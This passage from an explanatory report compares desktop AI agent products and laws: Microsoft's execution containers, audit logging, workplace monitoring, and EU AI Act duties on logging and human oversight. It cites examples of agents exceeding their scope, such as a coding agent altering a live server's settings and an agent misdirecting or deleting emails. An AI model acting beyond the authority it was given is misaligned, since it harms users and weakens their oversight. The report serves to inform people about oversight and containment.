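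The preview was not ready to protect users' accounts. Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS* (2026). The first session containers also supported only non-interactive sessions.

Microsoft released MXC for general use on October 7, 2026. The company's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, explains why MXC enforces limits outside the agent, using the example of a coding agent that decides to change a live server's settings. The change might be the fastest way to finish the task but still exceed the authority the developer meant to give the agent. This is the same problem as the bookkeeper's scope, and Microsoft has made real progress on it.

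Auditing has advanced less. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three ways to run a container:

- In enforcement mode, Windows blocks any operation that the rules forbid.
- In learning mode, it blocks the operation and records the attempt.
- In permissive mode, it lets the operation through and records it.

The resulting reports help developers identify the permissions an agent needs, but they would be of little use to the bookkeeper. They are available only for process containers on Windows, and they list operations that the rules don't allow. If the rules allow the agent to use her mail server, a reminder sent to the wrong client would not appear in the reports. Clubic's account of the release mentions no tamper-evident log.

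For the same reason, a container would probably not have protected Yue's messages. Once OpenClaw had permission to reach her mail service, a rule about network addresses could not distinguish reading an email from deleting it.

The promised separation of agent and user activity is also incomplete. A session container has its own account on the computer, but workplaces also need to tell agent and user activity apart in company systems. Microsoft plans to do this through Entra, its identity management service. In October, Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) listed this among the features left for later. In late November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still said that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions". Another company post, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, describes identity controls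 as if they already made clear which agent had acted. The first two sources are more specific, so they are a better guide to what a buyer gets.

MXC also protects users only when an agent's maker adopts it. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw already support it, and Clubic reports that Anthropic plans to add it to Claude Code. A user who installs another agent on Windows 11 cannot assume that it runs in a container.

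Microsoft keeps giving its agents more to do. At its Ignite conference in November, it showed Copilot finding, moving and renaming local files on suitably equipped computers, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026). It also announced that it would work with the US standards agency NIST and 40 organizations to write open standards for AI systems that outsiders can audit. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the announcements, only 76 of them ready for general use. Autopilot, an agent meant to keep tasks going around the clock, was among those that needed early access, an extra license or both.

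### At home and at work

On a home computer, the same person usually sets the task, owns the machine and bears the consequences. That person may have no usable log, but nobody else is likely to be reading one. On a shared computer, however, if one family member with administrator rights turns on Microsoft's experimental setting, it applies to every account.

At work, the employer often decides what the agent may do and who can see its record. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which lets administrators discover, monitor and govern agents on Windows and in the cloud (HotHardware, *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event*). Companies have registered more than 50 million agents with it, according to Dinheiro Vivo. Millward (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, that administrators would "soon" also be able to set their own limits on process containers through Intune,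 Microsoft's device-management service.

An employer can also keep the agent off the employee's computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a separate cloud computer that the employer manages. Microsoft argues that agents on local or unmanaged machines leave gaps in identity, policy enforcement and auditability. If an attacker takes over the cloud computer, the employer can discard it, but would lose the evidence too unless it had first stored the action trace elsewhere.

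These controls help an employer who has to answer for misdirected emails or leaked files. But a log of an agent's work can also show how its user works, including when she delegated a task, what she asked for, and how quickly she approved each prompt. If she worked for an accounting firm, her manager could use the log to blame her for the reminder to Hartwell, while she couldn't see the entry showing that the agent had confused the names.

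This arrangement is in tension with Microsoft's own principles, under which only the owner on whose behalf an agent acts should have special access to it, not administrators. In a workplace, the employee gives the instructions, but the employer may count as the owner. A fair system would let employees read the entries about tasks they delegated, even if only an administrator could change the retention period.

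According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, project files, instructions and memory are stored on the user's computer when Cowork runs locally and with the user's Claude account when it runs in the cloud. Local storage gives employees more privacy, but an employer may need access to an employee's computer to investigate a mistake.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on logging and human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. A self-employed bookkeeper who uses an agent for her clients is a deployer, but someone who uses the same agent to plan a family holiday is not.

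Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

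Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A desktop agent is more likely to fall into the first group.

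Whether an agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose, and operating a computer is not itself a listed high-risk purpose. Sorting invoices and reminding companies to pay would not make an agent high-risk, but ranking job applicants or assessing whether private individuals are creditworthy normally would. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as a narrow procedural task that poses no significant risk. An agent that only renamed the files of job applications might qualify for this exemption, but not if it also profiled the applicants.

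General-purpose agents are hard to classify this way because the same program can do either kind of job. Under Article 25, a person who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the bookkeeper set up her agent to rank job applicants for a client, she could become responsible for its logging and oversight functions. She can't practically redesign a commercial agent, so she would need to choose a product made for ranking applicants.

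Even a compliant log might not give her what AgentTrace's users found helpful. Article 12 does not expressly require provenance for each action, a readable summary or protection against tampering. Article 13 does require providers to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The power to reverse an output helps with some mistakes, such as a bad ranking of applicants, but not with a sent email.

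Under Annex III, AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior can be high-risk. If an accounting firm used such a system to grade its staff from their agents' logs, the system could fall under the Act even though the agents did not.

Two other sets of EU rules can apply to ordinary agents now. The first is data protection law, under which an employer needs a legal basis for keeping logs about identifiable employees and must not collect more than necessary. An employee can generally ask for a copy of her personal data in those logs. The bookkeeper has similar duties toward the people named in her logs, so the law, as well as good practice, gives her reason to keep them only briefly. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would apply to her only if her agent became high-risk. Data protection law exempts purely personal use at home.

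The second, Article 50 of the AI Act, requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could matter when an agent opens a chat with a shop's customer service. It is less clear that the article covers a reminder the bookkeeper told the agent to send in her name.

### What accessibility law covers

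The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers certain consumer products and services, including computers and their operating systems, online shopping, banking and electronic communications such as email. Companies that provide them must generally make them usable for people with disabilities. Very small service providers are exempt, and others can claim an exception if compliance would impose a disproportionate burden.

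The Act's list does not include AI agents or desktop software in general, but an agent may still be covered as part of something that is listed. An agent built into Windows could count as part of a consumer operating system, and one on a bank's website as part of the banking service. A separately installed agent is harder to bring under the Act. Its maker may have to sell subscriptions through an accessible website but not have to make the agent itself work with a screen reader.

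The Act could also help agents indirectly, because properly named buttons on shopping and banking sites are easier for both agents and screen readers to use, though they don't make an agent tell its user what it pressed.

Providers of high-risk AI systems will have a stronger obligation, because Article 16 of the AI Act requires them to meet the EU's accessibility requirements. From December 2027, a blind recruiter could therefore have a clearer legal claim to an accessible agent for screening applicants than a blind bookkeeper has to one for sorting invoices.

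### How provision compares with users' needs

Users wanted agents to do tasks correctly and to ask when a request was unclear. No law guarantees either for everyday tasks. Anthropic warns that complex tasks "sometimes need a second try", and repeating a task could create duplicate reminders.

Google's 2025 design comes closest to the preview that the Virginia Tech students wanted, because its agent is supposed to pause before sending a message or completing a purchase. Anthropic asks users about programs rather than individual messages, and Microsoft doesn't firmly promise to ask before each email. No one has published how often these prompts catch wrong recipients, so even Google's may catch fewer than users hope.

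Current products do better at letting users interrupt an agent. All five offer a way to stop it or take over, although OpenClaw's users may need to know the right command. The documentation is much less informative about what happens next, such as whether the agent reports its last completed action or checks what the user changed during a takeover.

Limits on access have improved most in the past year. Windows can now enforce boundaries that a model cannot change, and Anthropic lets users block whole programs. These limits would protect the bookkeeper's payroll if she kept it in a separate folder, but they still cannot restrict the agent to her 12 reminders.

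The largest gap is in showing users what the agent did. Google described a list of steps that the user can follow during a task, and OpenClaw saves transcripts, but people struggled to find errors in such chronological records. Anthropic's and Microsoft's guides describe neither a record arranged for the user nor a way to undo the agent's actions. The record would be easier to add than undo, and without it users may not know that there is anything to undo.

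Blind users have the least assurance, because neither Anthropic nor Microsoft states whether a screen reader can announce the agent's actions, read its prompts or reach its controls. Colazzo and Anzillotti describe how agent browsers such as Atlas and Comet signal visually that the agent is in control. A spoken message could give a blind user the same information.
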